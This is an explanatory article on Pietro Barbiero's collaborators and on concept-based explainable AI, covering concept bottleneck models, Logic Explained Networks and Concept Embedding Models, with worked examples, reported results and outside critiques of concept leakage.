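# Pietro Barbiero's collaborations and influence in concept-based explainable AI

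## Who is Pietro Barbiero, and with whom has he worked?

Pietro Barbiero is an artificial intelligence researcher at IBM Research in Zurich. He works on concept-based explainable AI, building neural networks that base their predictions on concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, such as "has white wings". Nearly all of his papers have several authors, often the same people from paper to paper, so it is seldom possible to credit an idea to him alone.

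### Concepts and the concept bottleneck model

A neural network that identifies birds converts the pixel values of a photograph into a species name using many learned numbers, few of which stand for anything a birder would recognise. One way to deal with this is post hoc explanation, which leaves the network unchanged and uses a second method to try to work out what drove its answer. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels that most influenced one prediction. It can highlight the wing without showing whether the wing's colour or its shape mattered.

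Post hoc methods can also look for concepts, by checking whether some combination of the network's internal values tracks a concept such as wing colour. This works only if the network happens to have learned the concept. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used simple linear classifiers to read birds' attributes off the internal values of an ordinary bird-recognition network. The classifiers got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for networks that had learned the attributes in training.

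The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that its structure shows how it reaches its predictions. The best-known example is probably the concept bottleneck model (CBM) of Koh and colleagues. They used modern networks to revive an older idea, whose earlier versions had been less accurate than networks that predict the answer directly from pixels.

A CBM consists of two functions. The first, *g*, takes the input *x* (a picture's pixels) and returns a list of *k* concept scores, *ĉ* = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, takes those scores and returns the label, *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*), so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). The scores are called a "bottleneck" because the picture can influence the label only through them. Training requires examples that come with the right label and the right value of every concept, but the trained model needs only the picture.

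Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two functions. In the independent version, *f* learns from the true concept values. In the sequential version, *g* learns first and *f* then learns from *g*'s predictions, including its mistakes. In the joint version, both learn at once, and a weight λ sets how heavily concept errors count relative to label errors. The bird dataset had 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes for wing colour, beak shape and so on. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, the other two about 24%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. On a second task, grading arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, the joint and sequential models did slightly better than the ordinary network. How much accuracy the bottleneck loses thus depends on the task, and much of the later work by Barbiero and his co-authors tries to recover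 such losses.

In return, the bottleneck lets a person correct a wrongly predicted concept at test time, and the model then recomputes its label. Suppose *f* handles two species and four concepts. Its total for "crow" is 3 × "black wings" plus 1 × "thick bill", its total for "gull" is 2 × "white belly" plus 1 × "webbed feet", and it picks the species with the higher total. The photograph shows a crow in strong sunlight with gleaming wings. The function *g* returns 0.2 for black wings, 0.9 for thick bill, 0.4 for white belly and 0.8 for webbed feet. That gives the crow 1.5 and the gull 1.6, so the model answers "gull". A birder sees the mistake in the list of concepts and sets "black wings" to 1. Without any change to the image or another run of *g*, the crow's total rises to 3.9 and the answer changes to "crow".

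This works because the pixels affect the label only through the concepts. A network that predicts both the concepts and the label directly from the same internal values could show the birder an identical list, but editing that list would not change the label, as Koh and colleagues point out. When they simulated corrections on their CBMs, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

Intervening on a concept changes the model's value for that concept but shows nothing about cause and effect in the world. Koh and colleagues note that correcting a model's value for knee swelling can improve its arthritis grade even if swelling does not cause arthritis. A concept's name is also little guarantee of what its score measures. In *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026), Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, including Barbiero, warn that a score labelled "has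 stripes" may actually respond to a texture or background that tends to accompany stripes. Users of an ordinary CBM have no direct way to check this.

### From Turin to IBM Research

Barbiero comes from Turin and studied computer science and mathematics. According to Eddington's *Pietro Barbiero*, a profile from the final year of his doctorate, he spent time during his master's at Biolint, a start-up that used machine learning to match antibiotics to cases of sepsis. He moved to Cambridge in 2020 for his PhD. On GitHub, he listed his subjects as explainable AI, deep learning and neuro-symbolic models, which combine neural networks with logic.

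The earliest publications on Pietro Barbiero's page in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science, date from 2017 and concern facial emotion recognition and methods for summarising data. Papers on gene expression and on choosing small, representative training sets followed. The first listed work on concepts dates from 2021.

After his doctorate he went to the Università della Svizzera italiana (USI) in Lugano, whose page *Pietro Barbiero* now lists him as a former member of a research group. By 2025 he was a Swiss Postdoctoral Fellow at IBM Research, according to his slides for *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero and Espinosa Zarlenga, 2025). *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026), which proposes a way of drawing interpretable networks as diagrams, still gives IBM as his affiliation in August 2026. He wrote that paper alone, which is unusual for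 him, as dblp listed no solo work by him up to April 2026.

Making the case for the field, Barbiero told Eddington that many AI models are powerful and accurate but "not interpretable, and thus not yet ...". Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) later argued in *The Standard Interpretable Model* that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from the way people design models and need not exist.

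### The collaborators, place by place

Barbiero's longest partnership is with Gabriele Ciravegna, and it began before either of them worked on concept-based AI. Their first joint paper, *Discovering Hierarchical Neural Archetype Sets*, appeared in 2017. By the end of 2020 they had co-written ten works, mostly on clustering and genetic data. Ciravegna received his PhD under Marco Gori in 2022 and held postdoctoral posts at Université Côte d'Azur and the Politecnico di Torino. According to his We Make Future speaker biography, he now works at the AI laboratory of the Intesa Sanpaolo Innovation Center.

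Gori connects Barbiero to **Siena**, where Stefano Melacci, Michelangelo Diligenti and Francesco Giannini also worked. Barbiero's first papers with Gori, Melacci and Giannini all date from 2021. Ciravegna co-authored all of them, so he probably connected Barbiero to the group. This group developed Logic Explained Networks (LENs), networks over concepts from which a person can read short logic rules. Ciravegna is first author of the main LEN paper. Diligenti joined the collaboration in 2022 and has co-authored six works with Barbiero. Giannini has moved to Pisa, first to the Scuola Normale Superiore and then to the university, and has become Barbiero's most frequent co-author after Ciravegna.

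In **Cambridge**, Barbiero worked first with Pietro Liò. They started in 2020 with medical modelling, in *The Computational Patient has Diabetes and a COVID*, and later turned to concepts for graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms of a molecule. All but one of their joint works first appeared between 2020 and 2023. Barbiero's first joint work with Mateja Jamnik was *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks*, in 2022. Eight of their ten joint works also involve Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who began a Cambridge PhD in 2021, according to Gates Cambridge's *Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga*. He is first author of the paper on Concept Embedding Models (CEMs), which represent a concept by vectors instead of a single score. By the time of his 2026 tutorial with Barbiero, *Foundations of Interpretable Deep Learning*, he was a Junior Research Fellow at Oxford.

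Giuseppe Marra is at KU Leuven in Belgium, though many of his papers with Barbiero have co-authors from the Siena group. Their joint work begins with CEMs in 2022 and continues with the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) in 2023, which composes a logic rule for each input. Ciravegna, Giannini, Liò, Jamnik, Espinosa Zarlenga and Marra all co-wrote both papers, which come closest to bringing the whole network together. Marra also co-wrote Relational Concept Bottleneck Models and, with his Leuven colleague David Debot, Concept-Based Memory Reasoning.

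Gabriele Dominici writes in *About me* that Barbiero co-supervised him in Cambridge for a master's degree, with Liò, and then at USI in Lugano for a doctorate, with Marc Langheinrich and Martin Gjoreski. SHARCS (2023), a method for sharing concepts between different kinds of data such as images and text, dates from the Cambridge period. Dominici is also first author of two later models from the Lugano years, Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models and Causal Concept Graph Models.

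The table counts joint works listed in dblp as of 1 April 2026. It treats a preprint and its published version as one work, but counts the summary and proceedings of a 2024 workshop separately. It excludes two software releases with Liò.

| Collaborator | Earlier affiliation | Latest affiliation | First joint work | Main joint works | Joint works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriele Ciravegna | Politecnico di Torino | Intesa Sanpaolo Innovation Center | *Discovering Hierarchical Neural Archetype Sets* (2017) | LENs, CEMs, DCR, Relational CBMs | 27 |
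| Francesco Giannini | Siena | Pisa | LEN software library (2021) | LENs, CEMs, DCR, Counterfactual CBMs | 23 |
| Pietro Liò | Cambridge | Cambridge | *The Computational Patient has Diabetes and a COVID* (2020) | LENs, CEMs, DCR | 22 |
| Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga | Cambridge | Oxford | CEMs (2022) | CEMs, DCR, Causal Concept Graph Models | 12 |
| Giuseppe Marra | KU Leuven | KU Leuven | CEMs (2022) | DCR, Relational CBMs, Memory Reasoning | 11 |
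| Mateja Jamnik | Cambridge | Cambridge | *Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) | CEMs, DCR | 10 |
| Gabriele Dominici | Cambridge | USI | SHARCS (2023) | Counterfactual CBMs, Causal Concept Graph Models | 9 |

The two 2026 papers on prototypes and on the Standard Interpretable Model came after that date. They add two works to Marra's total and one each to the totals of Giannini, Jamnik and Espinosa Zarlenga. These totals count joint publications, not what each person contributed.

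### What the later joint models add

Koh and colleagues' design does not specify what kind of function *f* should be. A linear layer is easy to interpret but fails on harder tasks, while a neural network handles them but hides how it combines the concepts. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (NeurIPS 2024), Debot, Giannini and colleagues replace *f* with a learned rulebook. In each rule, every concept is required to be present, required to be absent, or irrelevant. A rule for "apple" might require "red" and the absence of "square". For a given picture, a neural network picks one rule, which is then evaluated on the predicted concepts using ordinary logic. Because engineers can read the whole rulebook, they can prove properties of the model before anyone uses it, for example that it will never answer "apple" when the concept "blue" is active, whichever rule the network picks.

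Debot and colleagues also prove that the model can match any yes-or-no classifier, however poor its concepts. The proof needs only three rules: one that is always true, one that is true only when every concept is present, and one that is true only when every concept is absent. For any picture, at least one of these rules yields "yes" and at least one yields "no", so the neural network can produce either answer by choosing the rule. In that case the rules are readable but explain nothing, because the opaque network has made the decision. Debot and colleagues acknowledge this, and they train the model towards rules that resemble the concept patterns of the examples to which they apply. How much a user learns from the rules depends on how well that training works.

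Relational Concept Bottleneck Models, also from NeurIPS 2024 and with Barbiero as first author, extends CBMs to data in which the objects are linked. An ordinary CBM bases each prediction on a single input. The relational version can also use the concepts of other objects, for example by predicting a scientific paper's topic partly from the papers it cites.

Dominici's two models appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, and both build on intervention. With an ordinary CBM, a user who wants to know what would have changed the label from "crow" to "gull" has to edit concepts and watch the result. A Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Model predicts the label and also produces an alternative set of concepts that would have changed it. In the basic CBM, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged, even when they are clearly related. Causal Concept Graph Models arrange concepts in a graph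 in which some depend on others, so correcting one updates everything that depends on it. The graph describes how the model reaches its answer, which may differ from how the concepts affect one another in the real world.

None of these changes settles whether "has stripes" really means stripes, a problem Colamonaco and colleagues address in a 2026 paper from Leuven and IBM. Their model cuts an image into parts, matches each part to one of a set of learned example images called prototypes, and gives the part that prototype's concepts. A user can look through the prototypes to see what the model counts as grey hair, for example, and relabel or delete any that look wrong, which also corrects the model for every later image. The researchers report accuracy close to that of leading CBMs, but their method needs an additional network to cut up the images, as well as the concept labels that CBMs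 normally need.

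## How do Logic Explained Networks work, and who took them up?

A Logic Explained Network (LEN) can serve as *f*, the label predictor in a concept bottleneck model, and produces a logic rule describing how the label depends on the concepts. It also works without a bottleneck on data whose columns people already understand, such as a patient's age or blood pressure.

The idea began in Siena, without Barbiero's involvement. In 2020 Ciravegna, Giannini, Gori, Melacci and their colleague Marco Maggini published the ψ network, designed to explain the decisions of an existing model. Every neuron in a ψ network can be turned into a formula, because it produces a value between 0 and 1 and has very few inputs. Four true-or-false inputs have only 16 combinations, so it is easy to list what the neuron does with each, but the list for a hundred inputs would be too long to complete. To keep the inputs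 few, training pushes the weights towards zero, and a pruning step then removes most of the connections.

The pruning reduces accuracy. In *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021) concede that this loss makes ordinary decision trees look more attractive. They propose the entropy-based network instead, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2022 with Barbiero as first author. A second paper, by the same six researchers and Maggini, sets out the general LEN framework. It appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023 with Ciravegna as first author. The framework covers networks that classify and explain themselves, networks that explain a separate black-box model, and some uses on unlabelled data. In an overview chapter, *Neuro Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks*, the group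 credits LENs to both papers.

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues released the code in July 2021, before either paper appeared in its conference or journal. Their free package, described in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, supports ψ networks, entropy-based networks and plain multi-layer networks. A user can train a model and print its rules in a few dozen lines of code.

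### From concept scores to a rule

The entropy-based network has a special first layer and leaves later layers unpruned. Each class gets its own copy of the first layer. One example is the class "crow" with the concepts "black wings", "thick bill" and "webbed feet".

The layer first works out how relevant each concept is. A set of weights leads from concept *j* to the neurons of the layer, and the relevance γⱼ is the sum of their absolute values, known as the L1 norm. Suppose that training has arrived at 3 for black wings, 2.8 for thick bill and 0 for webbed feet. A softmax function then makes the concepts compete by turning these relevances into shares of a fixed total:

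αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ)

The user sets the temperature τ. At τ = 1, the shares are about 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03. The layer divides each share by the largest, which gives 1, 0.82 and 0.05, and multiplies the concept scores by these numbers before passing them on. The rest of the network therefore receives the "webbed feet" score at a twentieth of its original value.

The temperature τ matters a good deal. Dividing by the largest share leaves exp((γⱼ − γₘₐₓ)/τ), so a concept keeps at least half its strength only if its relevance is within about 0.69τ of the highest. "Thick bill" would fall below half at τ = 0.2, while even "webbed feet", whose weights are all zero, would stay above half at τ = 5. Barbiero and colleagues used 0.7 on two of their datasets and 5 on the other two.

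Training penalises the network for relying on many concepts. It minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times the entropy of the shares, *H* = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ, summed over the classes. Entropy is zero when one concept has the whole share and highest when all concepts have equal shares. For the crow it is 0.79, against a maximum of 1.10 for three concepts. A larger λ gives shorter rules but may reduce accuracy. Barbiero and colleagues also tried the simpler L1 penalty on a toy problem in which the label depended on two of four features. With L1, an irrelevant feature kept a score of about 0.99, while the entropy penalty removed the irrelevant features.

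To extract a rule after training, the method applies a threshold of 0.5 in two places. It keeps a concept only if its rescaled share is at least 0.5, so "black wings" and "thick bill" survive. It then counts a surviving concept as true for a given photograph if the concept's score is at least 0.5, and treats the network's output in the same way. Running a set of photographs through the network might give this truth table:

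| Black wings | Thick bill | Photographs | Network answers "crow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 40 | yes |
| true | false | 6 | yes |
| false | true | 25 | no |

The table is empirical, meaning that it contains only combinations that occur in the data. No photograph lacked both features, so that row is missing. Each "yes" row becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and an "or" joins the rows. Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form:

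crow ↔ (black wings ∧ thick bill) ∨ (black wings ∧ ¬thick bill)

A standard algorithm can shorten this to "crow ↔ black wings". In practice, the method starts with the row that covers the most examples and adds others only if they make the rule more accurate on held-out data. If adding the row for the six thin-billed birds does not improve accuracy, the rule stays at "black wings and thick bill" and disagrees with the network on those six. The two can also disagree because the network receives scores of 0.55 and 0.95 as different numbers, whereas the rule treats both as "true". These disagreements are a reason to measure a rule's fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the network.

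### The 2021 experiment

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy-based network on four tasks. The first was to predict whether patients would survive intensive care, using 90 features from the MIMIC-II hospital database. The second was to recognise electoral democracies from 82 indices in V-Dem, which covers 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. The third was to tell odd from even handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts, and the fourth was to name the species in the CUB bird photographs from 108 attributes. They compared the network with methods including decision trees, ψ networks and Bayesian Rule Lists (BRL), a statistical method that selects rules from a pool of frequent patterns.

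| Task | Accuracy, entropy-based network | Accuracy, decision tree | Accuracy, black-box network | Rule fidelity | Terms in rule, entropy-based network / tree | Consistency, entropy-based network / BRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.05% | 77.53% | 77.81% | 79.11% | 3.5 / 66.6 | 29% / 30% |
| V-Dem | 94.51% | 85.61% | 94.53% | 90.90% | 3.1 / 30.2 | 46% / 73% |
| Odd or even | 99.81% | 99.75% | 99.72% | 99.63% | 50 / 47.5 | 100% / 100% |
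| CUB birds | 92.95% | 81.62% | 93.10% | 99.86% | 3.7 / 45.9 | 36% / 43% |

This was a good result for 2021. The network performed about as well as a black box on all four tasks, and on the bird data it beat the decision tree by 11 points with rules about a twelfth as long. The odd-or-even rule is long only because its format has to spell out each of five digits using all ten concepts. On the hospital data, however, the rule's predictions differed from the network's about one time in five, and a wrong explanation would do the most harm on that task.

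The rules themselves were less impressive than the network. When Barbiero and colleagues tested the rules on their own as classifiers, BRL's were more accurate on every dataset, by 3.7 points on MIMIC-II and by less than 1.5 elsewhere. The entropy-based network's rules were shorter, and it produced them faster. On the bird dataset, it took under three minutes to train and produce its rules, while BRL took about three days. The team tuned their own network but ran BRL on default settings because it was so slow, so the comparison may slightly favor the network.

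Consistency, which measures how often the same concepts appear in the rules when the model trains on different portions of the data, was the weakest point. The paper describes the entropy-based network as following BRL closely, which is fair for three of the tasks but hard to justify for V-Dem, where the network scored 46% and BRL 73%. A political scientist who retrained the model on a slightly different sample of countries could get an equally accurate classifier with different rules for what makes a country a democracy.

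### Later work with Barbiero as co-author

Labelling concepts in images costs money, and Barbiero and colleagues suggested that finding concepts automatically could reduce the expense. Some follow-up work on graph neural networks pursued this idea. *Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning* (2021), by Georgiev, Barbiero and three co-authors, applied concept-based explanation to graph networks that learn to carry out algorithms.

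Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, including Barbiero and Liò, used an entropy-based network to explain an already trained graph network in *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (2022). An existing tool first picks out the part of each graph that mattered most to the prediction. The method then groups similar parts into clusters, treats each cluster as a concept, and trains the entropy-based network to imitate the graph network's answers from those concepts. It matched 96% of the answers on artificial test graphs, 81% on molecules and 85% on records of face-to-face contacts in a hospital. The team switched off the entropy-based network's mechanism for selecting concepts because the clustering already produced a small set. The method reduces the human work, but someone still has to look at examples from each cluster and name it.

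The rules exposed a mistake in how the graph network classified the artificial graphs. Graphs containing exactly two of three shapes (a house, a grid and a wheel) belonged to one class, and all other graphs belonged to the other. The network misclassified every training graph that contained all three shapes. The extracted formula also put those graphs in the wrong class, as a faithful explanation of the network should.

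*Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* (2023) applies a similar procedure to tissue images. It clusters the graph network's internal values and trains a LEN to explain each classification by which clusters are present or absent.

Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), again including Barbiero, applied LENs to text in *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification*. They found that the group's earlier method tended to give "noisy and verbose" explanations of single predictions, and proposed LENp, which alters words in the input to improve them. LENp did better on tests of sensitivity and faithfulness than LIME, a widely used post hoc method that gives each word an importance score. People in a survey also found the logic rules more useful and easier to use than LIME's scores.

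Rules for a whole class can also get long. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024), which adapts LENs to computer security, describes an option in the original framework for limiting their length. It considers only the *k* most accurate example-level rules and adds each one to the class rule only if doing so improves accuracy on held-out data.

### Use and criticism by outsiders

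Ghosh, Yu and colleagues at Boston University, the University of Pittsburgh and Meta AI built the entropy-based network into their own system. In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* (2023), they wrote that, unlike most concept-based models, it accounts for how concepts interact. Their method starts with a trained black box. A selector sends each image either to an entropy-based network, which learns to imitate the black box on the images it receives, or to a leftover model. The leftover model then replaces the black box and the process repeats, usually until the interpretable networks cover at least 90% of the images.

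As a baseline, they also replaced the usual label predictor in a CBM with the entropy-based network. This raised accuracy from 65% to 71% on the bird photographs but lowered it from 88% to 86% on a dataset of animals. Their own mixture reached 86% on the nine-tenths of bird images that it covered, and 84% on all the images when the leftover model handled the rest, compared with 88% for the black box. The 71% is far below the almost 93% from 2021, but the image networks and training differed, so we can learn little from comparing the two results.

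Ghosh and colleagues object to using a single interpretable function for an entire dataset. For the bay-breasted warbler, the baseline's rule used the same concepts for every photograph, while their mixture relied on grey legs for some and a solid belly pattern for others. The objection seems right for a class whose members vary in appearance. Barbiero and his co-authors took a similar approach in 2023 with the Deep Concept Reasoner, which builds a rule for each input and then uses the LEN method to combine these rules into one for the class.

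The Boston team's most practical result was repairing a black box they had trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds. It recognised 96% of waterbirds photographed on water but only 67% of those on land. The rule for one misclassified waterbird contained the concept "forest", which suggested that the model was relying on the background. After the team removed the background information and retrained the model, accuracy was between 89% and 91% in both settings.

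Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues in Hyderabad (2025) make a more basic criticism in *LogicCBMs*, pointing out that a LEN's rules come from a truth table built after training. They instead put logic gates between the concepts and the label and train them with the rest of the model. One gate is "either but not both", which disjunctive normal form can express only by writing out both cases.

Barbiero and colleagues had already argued in 2021 that their approach is more than a post hoc method, because the special layer and the entropy penalty shape the network while it learns. This fairly describes the training but does not fully answer the objection, because the rule is still separate from the network that makes the prediction. How far one can rely on the rule depends on its fidelity score, which was excellent on the bird data and poor on the intensive care data.

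Vemuri and colleagues also compared their model directly with a LEN on the birds, giving both models the true concept values. Their model reached 64% and the LEN 51%. However, the LEN they chose was a ψ network, the heavily pruned design from 2020 that the entropy-based network had already outperformed.

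## How do Concept Embedding Models work, and why did they become a common baseline?

Concept Embedding Models (CEMs) represent each concept with a vector instead of the single score a CBM uses. This differs from Logic Explained Networks, which change how a model gets from concepts to a label.

Lists of concepts are seldom complete. If two bird species differ only in leg colour and nobody labelled leg colour, a CBM has no proper way to tell them apart. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), including Barbiero, measured the loss of accuracy in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*. With all 112 concepts, a CBM identified 71% of the birds in the CUB photographs, about as many as an ordinary network. With a random quarter of the concepts, it identified 56%.

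An earlier remedy, the hybrid CBM, adds neurons without concept labels to the bottleneck. These can encode information that the concepts miss, so accuracy recovers. But the label predictor may then rely mostly on the extra neurons, in which case correcting a concept has little effect.

### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced the CEM in *Concept Embedding Models*. The paper has twelve authors and credits the first two equally.

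A CEM first turns the picture into a list of internal numbers. From these, two small layers per concept compute two vectors of length *m*: ĉᵢ⁺, which stands for concept *i* being true, and ĉᵢ⁻, which stands for it being false. The model computes both for every picture. A scoring function then takes the pair and estimates the probability that the concept is present:

p̂ᵢ = σ(*W*[ĉᵢ⁺, ĉᵢ⁻] + *b*)

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and all concepts share the same weights *W* and *b*. The probability sets the proportions in which the model mixes the two vectors:

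ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ)ĉᵢ⁻

The mixed vectors of all the concepts, placed end to end, form the bottleneck, and a linear layer predicts the label from them.

Suppose for one photograph the "true" vector for "white wings" is (2, 0), the "false" vector is (0, 1), and the model gives white wings a probability of 0.1. The mixture is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). If the label predictor adds the first number minus the second to its score for "gull", this concept contributes −0.7. When a birder who can see that the wings are white sets the probability to 1, the vector becomes (2, 0) and the contribution rises to 2.

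Like a jointly trained CBM, a CEM is trained to minimise the label error plus the concept error multiplied by a weight, α. This alone gives the label predictor little exposure to corrected concepts, so Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues added RandInt, short for random interventions. During training, RandInt has a 25% chance of replacing each predicted probability with the concept's true value. The benefit levelled off at around 25%.

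RandInt also affects what the vectors learn. When it sets "white wings" to 1, the "false" vector drops out of the mixture, so the label error adjusts only the "true" vector. The vector that matches the facts therefore gets extra training in predicting the label, which matters for the later criticism.

### The 2022 results

The largest gain came on an artificial dataset called Dot. Each example has two arrows, each with its own reference arrow. The two concepts record whether each arrow points the same way as its reference, and the label records whether the two arrows point the same way as each other. The concepts do not determine the label, so models with one score per concept do badly. Models with embeddings beat them by up to 45 points, a figure Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report for hybrid CBMs and CEMs together. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with six concepts and 256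 classes, the CEM beat a network trained without concepts by 5 points.

To test whether the vectors still represented their concepts, the team devised the concept alignment score. It groups test examples by their vectors for one concept and checks whether the members of each group share that concept's true value. For true values *C* and groups Π, the score is 1 − *H*(*C*|Π)/*H*(*C*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A score of 1 means the group fully determines the concept. The final score is an average over concepts and different numbers of groups. CEMs scored about as well as scalar CBMs or better, while hybrid CBMs scored up to 25% lower than CEMs on Dot.

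In another test, the team trained a CEM and a hybrid CBM on 28 of the 112 bird concepts, then used a simple linear classifier to predict the other 84 from each bottleneck. Accuracy was 94.33% with the CEM's vectors and 91.83% with the hybrid's. The team took this as evidence that CEM vectors are more interpretable, but it could also mean that the vectors identify the species. The usual version of CUB gives every photograph of a species identical concept labels, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) stress in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, so vectors that merely identified the species would predict the missing concepts very well. They could also get a high alignment score, since a group containing a single species has only one value for each concept.

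The evidence on interventions is stronger. Correcting concepts raised the CEM's accuracy considerably but barely raised the hybrid's. CEMs trained without RandInt improved much less with corrections.

### How CEMs became a standard comparison

CEMs use the same training data as CBMs and allow the same corrections, but they lose far less accuracy when concepts are missing. In the 2025 comparison, the CEM's accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.4% when the bird concepts were cut to a quarter. CEMs are therefore an obvious baseline for any new model meant to be both accurate and correctable.

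By 2024, researchers were also building on the design. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes interventions for both CBMs and CEMs, and *Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies CEMs and RandInt to forecasting equipment failure. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) includes the CEM and its successor, the Deep Concept Reasoner, among its baselines. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) uses the name generically, defining "concept embedding model" broadly enough to include every CBM.

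The most informative outside test comes from the University of California San Diego. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) compare four "established" designs: the CBM, the CEM, the probabilistic CBM, which represents concepts as probability distributions, and the energy-based CBM, which learns concepts and labels jointly. They built artificial tasks so that they would know the true rule behind every label. In one task, models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types by their body parts. One version of this task uses an incomplete concept list, which includes only six of the ten foot shapes that appear in the test.

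| Concept list | Model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy with every uncertain concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | CBM | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Complete | CEM | 84.2% | 89.2% |
| Incomplete | CBM | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Incomplete | CEM | 85.8% | 87.6% |

An ordinary network reached 88%. The CEM did better than the CBM with the incomplete list, which is the situation its designers intended it for, but it did not outperform the ordinary network even with perfect corrections. With the complete list, the plain CBM was the better choice for anyone willing to correct it.

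Skirzyński and colleagues also explained why the CEM fell short. A classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet distinguished pointed from flat feet with 99% accuracy. Classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors contained the information about foot shape, but in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet could not use.

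In a second task, the models checked Sudoku boards and could pass uncertain cases to a person. The researchers measured the share of work saved after subtracting the effort of human checks. When people verified every concept on the boards passed to them, only the CEM saved significantly more work than it did without checks, 86% compared with 73%. With blurrier images, the CEM saved 53%, less than the plain CBM's 67%.

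### Where the extra accuracy comes from

The main objection to CEMs is that the label predictor receives a vector whose individual numbers have no agreed meaning, instead of the probability that the user sees. Suppose the scoring function gives no weight to the second number of the "true" vector for "white wings". The network could then use that number to record the species without changing the displayed probability.

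This is leakage, information about the label or input that a concept's representation carries beyond the concept's meaning. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) expresses it as *I*(*y*; ĉ | *c*), the amount of information the model's representation ĉ provides about the label *y* when the true concepts *c* are already known. It is zero when there is no leakage.

The 2022 paper already contained signs of leakage. Among birds with white wings, the "white wings" vectors clustered by species. The CEM also withstood a few wrong corrections better than scalar CBMs, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggested that the wrong vector still carried useful information about the label. They presented this robustness as protection against human error, but it also means that a user can give the model a false fact and see no effect.

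Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Alan Turing Institute, studied this problem in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Across their CEMs, label accuracy was higher when the vectors held more information about the label, but it did not track concept accuracy. Giving concepts more weight during training usually reduces leakage in CBMs. In CEMs, it removed leaked information from the displayed probabilities, but each concept's vector came to hold more information about other concepts.

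They also identified "alignment leakage", which they link to training with interventions. On two of five datasets, including CUB, the vector that matched a concept's true value contained more information about the label than the other vector. A correction can improve the answer because it selects the better-informed vector, even if the label predictor makes little use of the concept. Parisini and colleagues conclude that CEMs may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. Their figures for CEMs are best read as comparisons between settings, because estimates for long vectors are biased and the team could not subtract the information that the true concepts would provide.

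In their 2026 audit, Saralajew and colleagues, from NEC Laboratories Europe and the Politecnico di Torino, measured this more directly. They trained simple classifiers to predict the bird species using only a model's displayed concept scores, then compared the classifiers' accuracy with the model's own. They did this with the usual labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species, and with the original labels for each photograph.

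| Labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy from concept scores | Accuracy from vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | CEM | 76.9% | 69.7% | 75.0% |
| Per species | CBM | 72.6% | 69.0% | – |
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5% | 52.2% | 68.6% |
| Per photograph | CBM | 58.2% | 57.2% | – |

With the more realistic labels, about 15 points of the CEM's accuracy come from the vectors rather than from the scores that a user can inspect. A classifier given the true concepts for each photograph identified only 37.5% of the birds, so the CBM's scores must also contain information that the recorded concepts do not. Some of this information may be legitimate visual detail that yes-or-no labels miss.

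The audit also blurred the part of the bird that each concept referred to. The CEM's score for the concept fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet its species prediction changed in 19% of cases. This is probably the most worrying result for someone checking the model's reasoning, because the list of concepts stays almost the same while the evidence and the answer both change.

### The Deep Concept Reasoner

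The 2022 paper described the CEM as the first concept-based model that did not have to compromise between accuracy and interpretability. Within a year, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues raised the objection themselves, writing in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023) that models relying on concept embeddings "are not completely interpretable". They gave the example of a vector for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, where the individual numbers mean nothing to a person.

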